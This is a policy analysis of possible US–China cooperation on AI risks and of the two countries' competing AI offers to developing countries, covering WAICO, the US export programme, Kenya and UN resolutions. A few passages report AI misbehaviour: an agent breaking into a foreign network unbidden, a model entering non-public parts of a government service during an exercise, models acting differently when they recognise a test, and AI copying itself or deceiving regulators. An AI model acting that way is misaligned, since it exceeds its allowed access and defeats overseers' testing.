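Suppose, for illustration, that running an alert line takes 1 unit of effort and brings 10 units of benefit if the partner is honest. The line is worth running as long as the chance of honesty is above 10 percent. A mutual limit on frontier models requires much more trust. If a country gains 10 units when both sides comply but loses 30 when it complies and its rival cheats, the limit is worth joining only if the chance of honesty is above 75 percent.

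In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would explain how it assesses and reduces a risk, and would adopt only measures it wanted regardless of what the other did. Neither could cheat, because neither would have promised anything. But parallel action won't produce any restraint that a government doesn't already want, so it helps much less when the obstacle is competition than when it is ignorance.

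Sceptics also worry that a government expecting new restrictions might agree to a dialogue to buy time, or threaten to leave if the restrictions arrive. Xiao recommends that both sides avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. This is sensible diplomatic advice, but frequent rounds would leave no good time to introduce a new control. Washington has not held back so far, and its latest chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

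MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and refuse to trade chips for limits on open models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them. Excluding the controls helps keep them from being bargained away, but it protects the talks less, because Beijing can still cancel a meeting over a rule that isn't on the agenda.

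### Misuse by non-state groups

Bessent said in May that the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xiao considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Relative gains hardly matter here, because stopping a terrorist group from making a pathogen gives neither government an advantage over the other.

Asia Society argues that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the most tractable subject to start with, because both governments have named the risk in official documents and neither wants knowledge of these weapons to spread. The American side can draw on the work of the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories, which have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. However, they do this testing in a top-secret setting, which limits what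 they could tell Chinese counterparts.

Cyberattacks are harder to discuss. Xiao proposes a list of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks should spare, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities. She presents these as measures against non-state misuse, but they would matter at least as much for what the two states do to each other. Asia Society points to Chinese operations against American infrastructure and to the distillation of American models (training other models on their outputs), both of which make cyber particularly sensitive for Washington.

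Open-weight models complicate US–China cooperation on AI risks. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials work together to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, since both countries worry about thieves copying a model's weights. But China's leading companies publish most of their models' weights, so non-state actors can get those without stealing them. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides should study how to make open models safer, and that Washington should not press Beijing to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about how Beijing would react, but no known technique reliably stops users from removing a published model's safeguards, so their approach would not block the most likely route to misuse.

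### Incident alerts

The argument for cooperation is strongest where one side might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack, which is Xiao's main worry. An AI system might issue a false warning or break into a foreign network without being told to, and the affected government would have little time to decide whether it was deliberate. A call from the other side could prevent retaliation and would reveal little about how to build a better model.

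The recipient still has to believe the caller. A government whose spies had just been caught could claim that an AI agent had escaped its control by accident. The caller can make an honest alert more credible by including details the recipient can check, such as which machines the agent used and how to shut it out, although these would also be the most embarrassing details to disclose.

The governments also have not yet defined what counts as an incident. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it would be unclear from the two governments' published texts whether Washington should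 call Beijing.

Xiao would start with designated contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed something similar, which he called "selective sharing", at a panel in October. The two sides would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and put off negotiating exactly what each must disclose. This practice seems useful because officials who have discussed a few minor incidents will find a serious one easier to handle, although alerts matter least for incidents that are already public.

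### Methods for testing models

The experts' proposals overlap most on testing. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to compare how they test models before release, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. At the October panel, Sheehan said exchanges could help with building a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that can actually contain a capable model, and with testing a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

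Leaks are a bigger concern here than with alerts. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains some information about how to attack one. Suppose exchanging methods gives each country a safety benefit worth 3, but Chinese developers also pick up know-how worth another 3. The United States would then accept only if k is below 0.5, instead of below 1. Sheehan's two problems look like better choices than cyber tests because a sandbox reveals less about how to do harm. However, a laboratory that can control its models better can also sell more of them.

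Secrecy further limits which risks the two countries could manage together. Trump's June 2026 order directs national security agencies to develop a secret benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities. American officials could hardly share it with China, so they can't discuss in detail the test Washington cares about most.

The two sides also disagree about access to models. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily read this as a request for American technology. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company limited access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. It also turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. American evaluators, by contrast, can download most leading Chinese models and test them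 without asking permission. An exchange limited to methods avoids this dispute, but Chinese participants may reasonably feel that they benefit less from it than the Americans do.

According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging evaluation methods only if the exchange is reciprocal, and says China would not accept a place in risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Her position would be an obstacle if Washington expected Beijing to adopt American tests, but less of one if each side only explained its own.

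### Human control of military decisions

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Camp and Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed that official talks concentrate on military AI. Part of their reasoning was that Trump did not want to burden American companies, and military talks would leave commercial AI alone.

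Military AI is a difficult subject by the four premises. Both countries would suffer from an accidental war, and each can make one less likely. But a faster weapon is valuable mainly because the rival doesn't have it, so k is likely to be high, and neither military will let the other inspect its software. In 2023, China also declined to sign an American-sponsored declaration on responsible military AI, which 55 countries have endorsed. Camp and Bachman suggest China may have been reluctant to limit its military options.

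The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoided these problems because neither side had to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it a possible model for future understandings, in which the governments would negotiate only the timing and setting of an announcement. The same approach might work for the broader rule on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen, but only if both militaries already intend to follow it.

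Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add operational detail, according to aisafetychina. Britain and France made the same commitment jointly with the United States in 2022, as Camp and Bachman note, so of the three, only Russia would be new to it.

Detailed rules on AI in nuclear command and communications may be more useful than a general commitment. Sun considers a total ban unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses are acceptable. They might discuss, for example, whether software may discard a warning before an officer has seen it. Officials could work through such cases without revealing real systems. A working group in the track two talks already simulates typical military uses of AI to develop rules for them, and Xiao has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks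 more generally.

### Limits on frontier development

McGuire wants the dialogue to seek agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Few of the other experts think this is realistic. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the October panel that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. The analyst Paul Triolo made a milder proposal, that the governments define red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reject both proposals and would consider red lines only after a long period of building confidence.

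The premises about advantage and compliance both fail here, at least for now, because a common limit would let the country behind catch up and outsiders could not easily check compliance. The document comparison also showed only weak overlap on controls over inputs such as data and computing power, which are among the more practical ways to enforce a limit.

Limits can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a government gained 10 from a limit and lost 30 if its rival cheated, so it needed to be 75 percent confident that the rival would comply. If the limit prevented a catastrophe and was worth 90, 25 percent would be enough. Much of the disagreement about limits is about how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. In unofficial talks, scientists from China and the West have already agreed on some red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving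 its regulators. Governments don't have to act on them, but officials who changed their minds about the danger could start from that text.

### Who would do the work

Asia Society argues that neither government has a single body able to carry out what the leaders agree, even on a well-chosen subject. Such a body would need to understand how to test models, and it would need authority over national security, a grasp of industrial policy, diplomatic skill and access to the leader. Both governments have spread these across many agencies, and the people who know most about models usually have the least power. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

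Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it can't block a release. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for the time being. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward participant in early talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff, and his department doesn't normally handle AI.

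China's cyberspace regulator approves generative AI services for public use, while other ministries handle industry, research, policing and diplomacy. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but can't direct the others. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make inviting it awkward.

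MacCarthy and Schonander think mismatched delegations spoiled the Geneva talks, while Asia Society says the problem was that both sides sent generalists. MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending senior officials with enough authority, accompanied by people who know how to test a model, which would address either problem.

The gap matters more for some subjects than for others. An alert line could work with one office in each capital, if that office could quickly reach its own country's laboratories. Comparing test methods takes a standing group of specialists, but they don't need regulatory power. Limits on development would need a regulator in each country that could inspect laboratories and stop training runs, and neither country has built one. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push both governments to decide who is responsible. It suggests watching whether China's delegation includes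 Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and knows both the technology and the diplomacy.

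## What China and the United States each offer other countries

The 2026 dialogue has covered only risks, but both countries already compete to supply AI to the rest of the world. China's government publishes plans for helping developing countries, and Chinese companies provide most of the technology. On the American side, companies do nearly all of the work. A US aid agency also ran digital programmes until 2025, when the Trump administration closed it. The administration then set up a programme to promote exports.

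### China's plans and their results

Xi announced the first plan, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It contained principles but no projects. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards project in China, highlights two of the principles: countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and AI should be a public good developed under the United Nations.

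The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All followed in September 2024 and focused on developing countries. The next plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), covers hardware in more detail. In the English version on Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, China promises to speed up the building of clean power, networks and data centres around the world, and to promote "unified computing power standards". The standards could be worth a lot to Chinese companies, because a country that builds its first data centre to Chinese specifications will find it easier to buy Chinese equipment for the second.

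China's planning agency published another plan on 17 July 2026. Its eight initiatives cover data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, standards, safety and AI for the common good, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026).

Xi gave the firmest numbers in a speech the same day (Xi (2026), *Full text*). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU.

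China's training pledge is small for the number of countries it has to serve. If China divided the 1,000 places a year evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the main grouping of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight. That might be enough to train the core of a government's model-testing team if the courses were long and technical. Seminars lasting a few days would do much less, and Xi did not say how many of the 5,000 places would be in each type of course.

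It is harder to find out what China has delivered. Its workshops in Shanghai and Beijing had drawn participants from more than 40 countries by the start of 2026 (Okolo, 2026, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*). *South-South cooperation* (Tao, 2025), a short analysis from the consultancy Sinolytics, names three projects. A Chinese-backed centre in Laos is helping the country develop its own large language model, a China–ASEAN laboratory helped Malaysia create a model that complies with Islamic law, and a joint laboratory with Brazil is working on AI for farm machinery. Only the Malaysian model was finished when Tao wrote. China's planning agency also publishes an annual collection of success stories, ten of them in 2026, but the government selects these itself, and they don't show how many projects failed.

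After the Shanghai conference, Asia Times relayed claims by Chinese state media and commentators that China had forged AI partnerships with 28 nations there. The figure probably refers to the agreement founding a new AI organisation, which China and 28 other countries had signed on 16 July. A country's signature doesn't mean that China has started a project there.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

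The treaty creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025. Eight more countries signed the treaty on 30 and 31 July 2026, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). By 9 November, the ministry counted 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The ministry's spokesman still described the organisation as under preparation.

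The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it, so in early November it needed two more. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its job is to match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, build capability, align technical standards and governance rules, and encourage open-source development. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals and earn income from projects.

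A council of all WAICO's members makes decisions by consensus if possible. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members must be present, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. Magliveras worries about what would happen if WAICO started work with only three members, when two would make a quorum. He thinks a single vote could then decide a matter, although under the treaty's two-thirds rule that would happen only if the other member present abstained.

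Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The 37 on SESEC's August list include Kenya, Ethiopia, South Africa, Pakistan and Vietnam. They also include Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries that Washington's November chip rule singles out. India and Nigeria were not on the August list. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a way of bringing developing countries onto Chinese technology. She finds it more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, which did not do well, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes in it.

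WAICO has members and a treaty but has not yet produced any results of its own. In *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026), Schaefer's firm, Trivium China, interprets the July 2026 plan as WAICO's list of tasks, although the plan never mentions WAICO.

### The American export programme and the end of USAID's digital work

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched the resulting American AI Exports Program that October. Groups of companies, which the order calls industry-led consortia, apply to the program. Foreign governments can't apply, but they can negotiate with a consortium that wants to sell to them.

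Each consortium has to propose a full package. Under the order, the package must contain:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- measures to keep the models secure;
- applications for a particular use, such as health care, education or farming.

The proposal must also name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal support the companies want, and comply with American export controls. The Commerce Department chooses which proposals become priority packages, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The order provides no new money, but priority packages get better access to support that other agencies already provide: loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money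 for feasibility studies.

The list omits two layers that an AI service needs, electricity and skilled people. A consortium may include them but doesn't have to. The administration partly addressed the lack of skilled people in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented a Tech Corps that would send technically trained volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps. He also presented a program to include partner countries' own AI companies in the American packages, which addresses a common complaint that a full-stack package leaves local firms nothing to do.

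The finance behind the programme has been a weak point. A July 2025 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that funding was thin and scattered across several agencies. The Export-Import Bank normally requires at least 51 percent of a project's value to come from American goods or services. Its fund for competing with China covers ten sectors, including AI, but renewable energy and wireless communications received 88 percent of that support between 2020 and 2023. Carnegie also wanted Congress to raise the lending limit of the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in poorer countries. Congress raised it from $60 billion to $205 billion in December 2025, but the limit covers everything the corporation funds, not only AI.

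While the administration was building up exports, it dismantled most of the government's work on skills and institutions. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had been the main channel for American digital aid. According to Okolo, its closure in 2025 left many or all of its digital programmes without funding, including a Responsible AI programme. The State Department lost much of its own capacity when it broke up its cyberspace and digital policy bureau. AI Connect, a training programme the department ran with the Atlantic Council, has held no events since November 2024. Okolo could not establish the status of the partnership the department launched with large technology companies in 2024, which had announced $33 million after an earlier round of $15 million.

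These were small sums even before the cuts, and American companies probably spend far more on training and research centres abroad. But companies choose where to spend that money based on where they hope to sell. A public programme could pay for a regulator in a small country to learn how to test models, which companies have hardly any commercial reason to fund.

Okolo describes two deals backed by American public money. In November 2025 the State Department promised up to $150 million to Zipline, a Californian company whose drones deliver medical supplies, on condition that African governments sign contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubts that indebted governments can afford the contracts. In December 2024 the DFC joined Google and a Finnish development fund in a $90 million equity investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company that uses Nvidia's technology. The US government also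 has $300 million in Cassava's data-centre subsidiary. Okolo prefers the Cassava model because an African company owns the equipment and employs the engineers.

### The two offers side by side

| Layer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations by Chinese builders, often on credit from state banks | Some support for electrification; not a required part of the export package |
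| Chips and data centres | Huawei and Alibaba data centres and cloud services; few chips for export | Nvidia chips; Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds |
| Models | The best open-weight models, free to download | The strongest closed models, for a fee; weaker open-weight ones |
| Data | Promised in the July 2026 plan; joint work on local models | Data preparation and labelling systems in the export package |
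| Applications | Farming, weather warnings, public-sector and surveillance systems | Farming, health, software from start-ups |
| Skilled people | 5,000 training places over five years | Company training, university research, Tech Corps volunteers |

The United States' lead is clearest in chips and data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59 percent of the world's largest-scale data-centre capacity, according to figures Carnegie cites, and in mid-2025 China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export. China's strength is in open-weight models, and a country can already combine the two by running a Chinese model on American chips, without any agreement between the two governments.

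**Price.** Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, according to Carnegie. This is partly because Chinese technology companies, above all Huawei, receive tens of billions of dollars in state support, and partly because their products are so alike that they have to compete on price. With an open-weight model, the user pays only for the computing power. The American offer includes better hardware and the strongest models, but these may not be worth the extra cost to a ministry that answers farmers' questions.

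Language support can matter as much as price. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects, against 12 for Meta's Llama 4 in Carnegie's comparison. Carnegie is unsure whether the Chinese models are really so much better or their developers just advertise more boldly. A host country can find out cheaply by having native speakers test both.

**Conditions.** Chinese state banks usually lend without asking for economic or political reforms, although Carnegie notes that they may expect a borrower to support China's foreign policy. They have also lent to countries that Western lenders would refuse, which helps a poor country get its data centre but can leave it with a debt it can't repay. The American conditions are more explicit. Buyers of American chips have to follow American rules on who may use them. Carnegie recommends also asking hosts to align with US export controls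 and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems, in return for data centres and applications. The current programme doesn't include these terms, but a host should expect them to come up in negotiations.

In Washington, supporters of AI exports say openly that control is one of the benefits. Carnegie favours exporting cloud services partly because the United States can limit or cut off the computing power later. A Chinese cloud provider could do the same to its customers, and Beijing could order it to. A host country avoids this risk if it runs China's open-weight models on its own machines.

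How much weight a host should give the risk of losing a provider depends on what it uses the system for. Suppose an American provider would charge a ministry $1 million a year and a Chinese one $700,000, and that suddenly losing either would cost $2 million in emergency work. The Chinese provider is then the better choice unless its chance of disappearing in a given year is more than 15 percentage points higher, because 15 percent of $2 million equals the $300,000 annual saving. If the system runs hospitals and its loss would cost $20 million, a difference of more than 1.5 points reverses the choice. These numbers are invented, and a host could just as well find that the American provider is the riskier one.

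**Security.** A cloud operator can in principle access the data it stores. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a warrant demand data from American providers, even if they store it abroad. An American provider can contest a warrant in an independent court, which is a real advantage, though it may reassure a foreign ministry less than it would an American citizen. Running an open-weight model on local machines keeps the data away from both governments, but the model's built-in biases remain. Chen and Sukhatme note in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* that DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. This kind of bias matters a good deal in schools, though hardly at all in advice on crops.

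If an American cloud company leaves, the host country keeps little besides its data and trained staff. If a Chinese company leaves after building a data centre that the host owns, the host keeps the building and machines, but it usually still has to repay the loan, and it has to find spare parts and engineers who know the equipment. The host can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it stops getting updates. Training is the only part of either offer that the host keeps in full whichever supplier leaves, and it is one of the smallest parts of both.

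### Kenya, a customer of both

Chen and Sukhatme describe how African governments "mix and match" American and Chinese partners. Kenya, for example, has large projects from both. It also signed the WAICO treaty on the first day.

The largest American project is a $1 billion investment that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2024. The plan includes research on local-language models and a laboratory for AI skills, according to *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024). Its main component was a data centre running on geothermal power, which was due to open in May 2026. Construction had not begun by January 2026, according to Okolo, who cites reporting by Semafor that a listed company cannot justify an investment of that size with government contracts alone.

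The main Chinese project is smaller, but its data centre is built and now hosts government systems. In April 2019 Kenya signed a deal with Huawei for the data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. The project cost 17.5 billion shillings, then about $173 million, and was funded by a concessional Chinese loan. Measured by announcements, the American side is ahead in Kenya by nearly six to one, but as of January 2026 the American-led group had not built its data centre.

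The comparison is not entirely fair to the Americans. Konza is a conventional government data centre that Kenya ordered before the boom in large language models, whereas Microsoft and G42 wanted to serve a whole region with modern AI. Kenyan taxpayers must also repay the Chinese loan, while Microsoft and G42 would have risked their own money. A state bank that can wait decades for its return will finance some projects that a listed company won't, and some of those will turn out to be bad investments.

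American partners have done better with smaller projects. Researchers at Penn State University developed PlantVillage Nuru, an app that helps Kenyan farmers diagnose diseases in crops such as cassava, and IBM uses AI on satellite and map data to support reforestation. China has also announced AI farming projects in Kenya, and BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, has spoken in Nairobi about using AI to digitise seed systems. The American farming tools were in use when Chen and Sukhatme wrote, while the Chinese ones they mention were mostly proposals and talks. The usual view that China delivers while the United States talks is therefore accurate for data centres in Kenya, but nearly the opposite is true of farming software.

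If Huawei left, Kenya would still own the Konza centre but would have trouble maintaining it. If Penn State lost its funding, farmers could keep using Nuru on their phones because it works offline, but nobody would update it to recognise new diseases. Kenya would lose least if its own engineers could maintain both. Kenyans' most visible AI work for a foreign company was labelling traumatic content for OpenAI, which brought them wages and psychological harm but did not teach them to build or run models.

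### A right to develop or a market to win

China presents AI capability as a right of developing countries. Xi warned in Shanghai against creating "new historical injustice in AI", and his government calls the technology an international public good. The United States presents its AI exports as a way to win. The 2025 order is meant to get "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted around the world. But Okolo points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for other countries to adopt.

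In 2024 the United States offered other countries hardware and models together with responsible governance and ethical standards, according to Dohmen's memo, which draws on a private workshop held that July. Participants said that China, by contrast, kept capability separate from governance and told developing countries that Western rules would raise their costs and slow them down. By 2026 the Trump administration was also attacking regulation as a burden on innovation, so the two governments now sound more alike on this point.

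China has meanwhile become more involved in AI governance. Its July 2026 plan includes initiatives on standards and safety, and WAICO is supposed to align its members' rules. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing is turning from infrastructure towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. But China still doesn't usually make its help depend on how the host country governs AI. A government that wants face-recognition cameras without independent oversight can get them. Its officials may call that respect for sovereignty, but it leaves the people being filmed with less protection.

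China and the United States both have more mixed motives than they present. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Chinese rules and standards lowers barriers for Chinese exporters and raises costs for American ones. Tao, who is more sympathetic, also describes the partnerships as a way to sell DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips and cloud services. On the American side, a company that sells a hospital system to make money may still improve the hospital. The motive matters to the host country mainly because it helps predict what the supplier will do when the project stops being profitable.

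Each government accuses the other of making countries dependent. China replies that open models and local infrastructure make countries more independent. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai calls for a shift from transferring technology to "joint capacity building", with local computing, talent and tools for assessing safety, so that developing countries can sustain their AI themselves. This is a good answer for models a country has already downloaded, but a weaker one for future models. Schaefer expects the rising cost of training to tempt Chinese companies to close their models, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them. The answer also doesn't address dependence on Huawei's cloud or on loans from state banks.

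In New Delhi, Kratsios replied for the United States that no country can realistically make the whole AI stack itself, and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for one's own people. The first claim is right, at least for chips. Whether an American offer provides sovereignty in his sense depends on what the recipient owns. Cassava's data centres meet his definition because an African company owns the equipment. A ministry that rents a closed model from an American cloud owns only its data, and it has read that American strategists value the arrangement because Washington can end it.

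## Where the two have already worked together for other countries

In 2024, China and the United States each wrote a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and backed the other's. The two resolutions are the closest they have come to a common position on AI in other countries. Outside AI, they have worked together on a few aid projects, most of them small. Larger examples of cooperation between rivals date from the Cold War.

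### The two UN resolutions of 2024

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then US ambassador to the UN, began seeking China's support for the first resolution in December 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote*. American diplomats took comments from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, they added language on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband a country needs to use AI.

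Fifty-five countries, not including China, tabled the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March 2024. China became a co-sponsor before the Assembly adopted the text ten days later, and *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) puts the final number of co-sponsors at 123. Introducing the text, the American delegate said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

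China tabled its own draft on 25 June. The *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 27 other first sponsors, not including the United States. But the United States supported the text, which gathered more than 140 sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July. Only four countries were first sponsors of both the Chinese and US drafts: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia.

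The two resolutions are similar on help for poorer countries. In the American one, the UN General Assembly "calls upon" member states to "provide assistance to developing countries" through means including technology transfer, technical assistance and financing. In the Chinese one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly only "encourages" states to do more. "Calls upon" is the stronger verb in UN drafting, so the American text puts slightly more pressure on donors. The Chinese text addresses developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so", which lets China act as a donor without giving up its status as a developing country.

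Both resolutions qualify technology transfer with the words "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it, or charge for it, and still comply.

The resolutions differ more in emphasis. The longest paragraph of the American text lists 17 measures to make AI safe and trustworthy, such as testing systems before release and labelling AI-generated content. It also urges states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text mentions human rights too, but has more on training courses, laboratories and national development plans. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation.

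The resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". On the day of the vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help, then criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, but American officials had not accepted that reading when they agreed to the wording.

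Neither resolution commits anyone to a sum of money, a deadline or a shared project. The Chinese text comes closest to a joint project by encouraging states to set up "voluntary joint international research laboratories". Its most definite task falls to the UN Secretary-General, who had to report on developing countries' difficulties without any extra budget. General Assembly resolutions are also not binding. The two texts are useful for drafting a framework because they show that both governments could endorse the same general aims when doing so cost them nothing, but they are little evidence of whether the governments would pay for one.

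### The UN route since 2024

The UN has since set up two bodies, neither of which has power over any government. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, which found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. The panel also argued that countries differ in both their access to AI and their capacity to influence how it develops. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the panel's evidence.

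The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and that more than 60 ministers attended. Participants had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group that ranked capability building first, while most other groups put safety first.

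The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported agreement that countries need capacity, "not access alone", and that building it takes sustained investment. The co-chairs did not say who should invest.

China and the United States both took part in the inaugural UN Global Dialogue. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wanted the UN to remain the "main channel" and to focus on capability building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. A government that wants to run Chinese models on American chips could cite that definition to either supplier. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office,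 who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China and will do most good among other countries. Those countries could, for example, agree on common terms, risk categories and incident reports without either power's consent, so that a developer in a small country would not have to certify its product separately in every market. Costa Rica proposed a minimal version of this by 2027. But Tanner and colleagues note that the UN Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

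The UN still lacks money for AI capability. In a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. Split evenly among the G77's 134 developing countries, the fund would provide about $22 million each, roughly an eighth of what Kenya's Konza project cost. That wouldn't buy a country a large data centre, but it could pay for a lot of training and a share in computers owned by others.

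An earlier report by Guterres set out voluntary options for financing such a fund. In one, large technology platforms would give 0.01 to 0.05 percent of "relevant technology transactions", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Raising $3 billion at those rates would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions. The other options were contributions from digital asset exchanges and co-financing with development banks.

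In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still being designed more than a year after the idea took shape. A cheaper scheme, a UN-backed network on AI capability, had got further, and more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for it.

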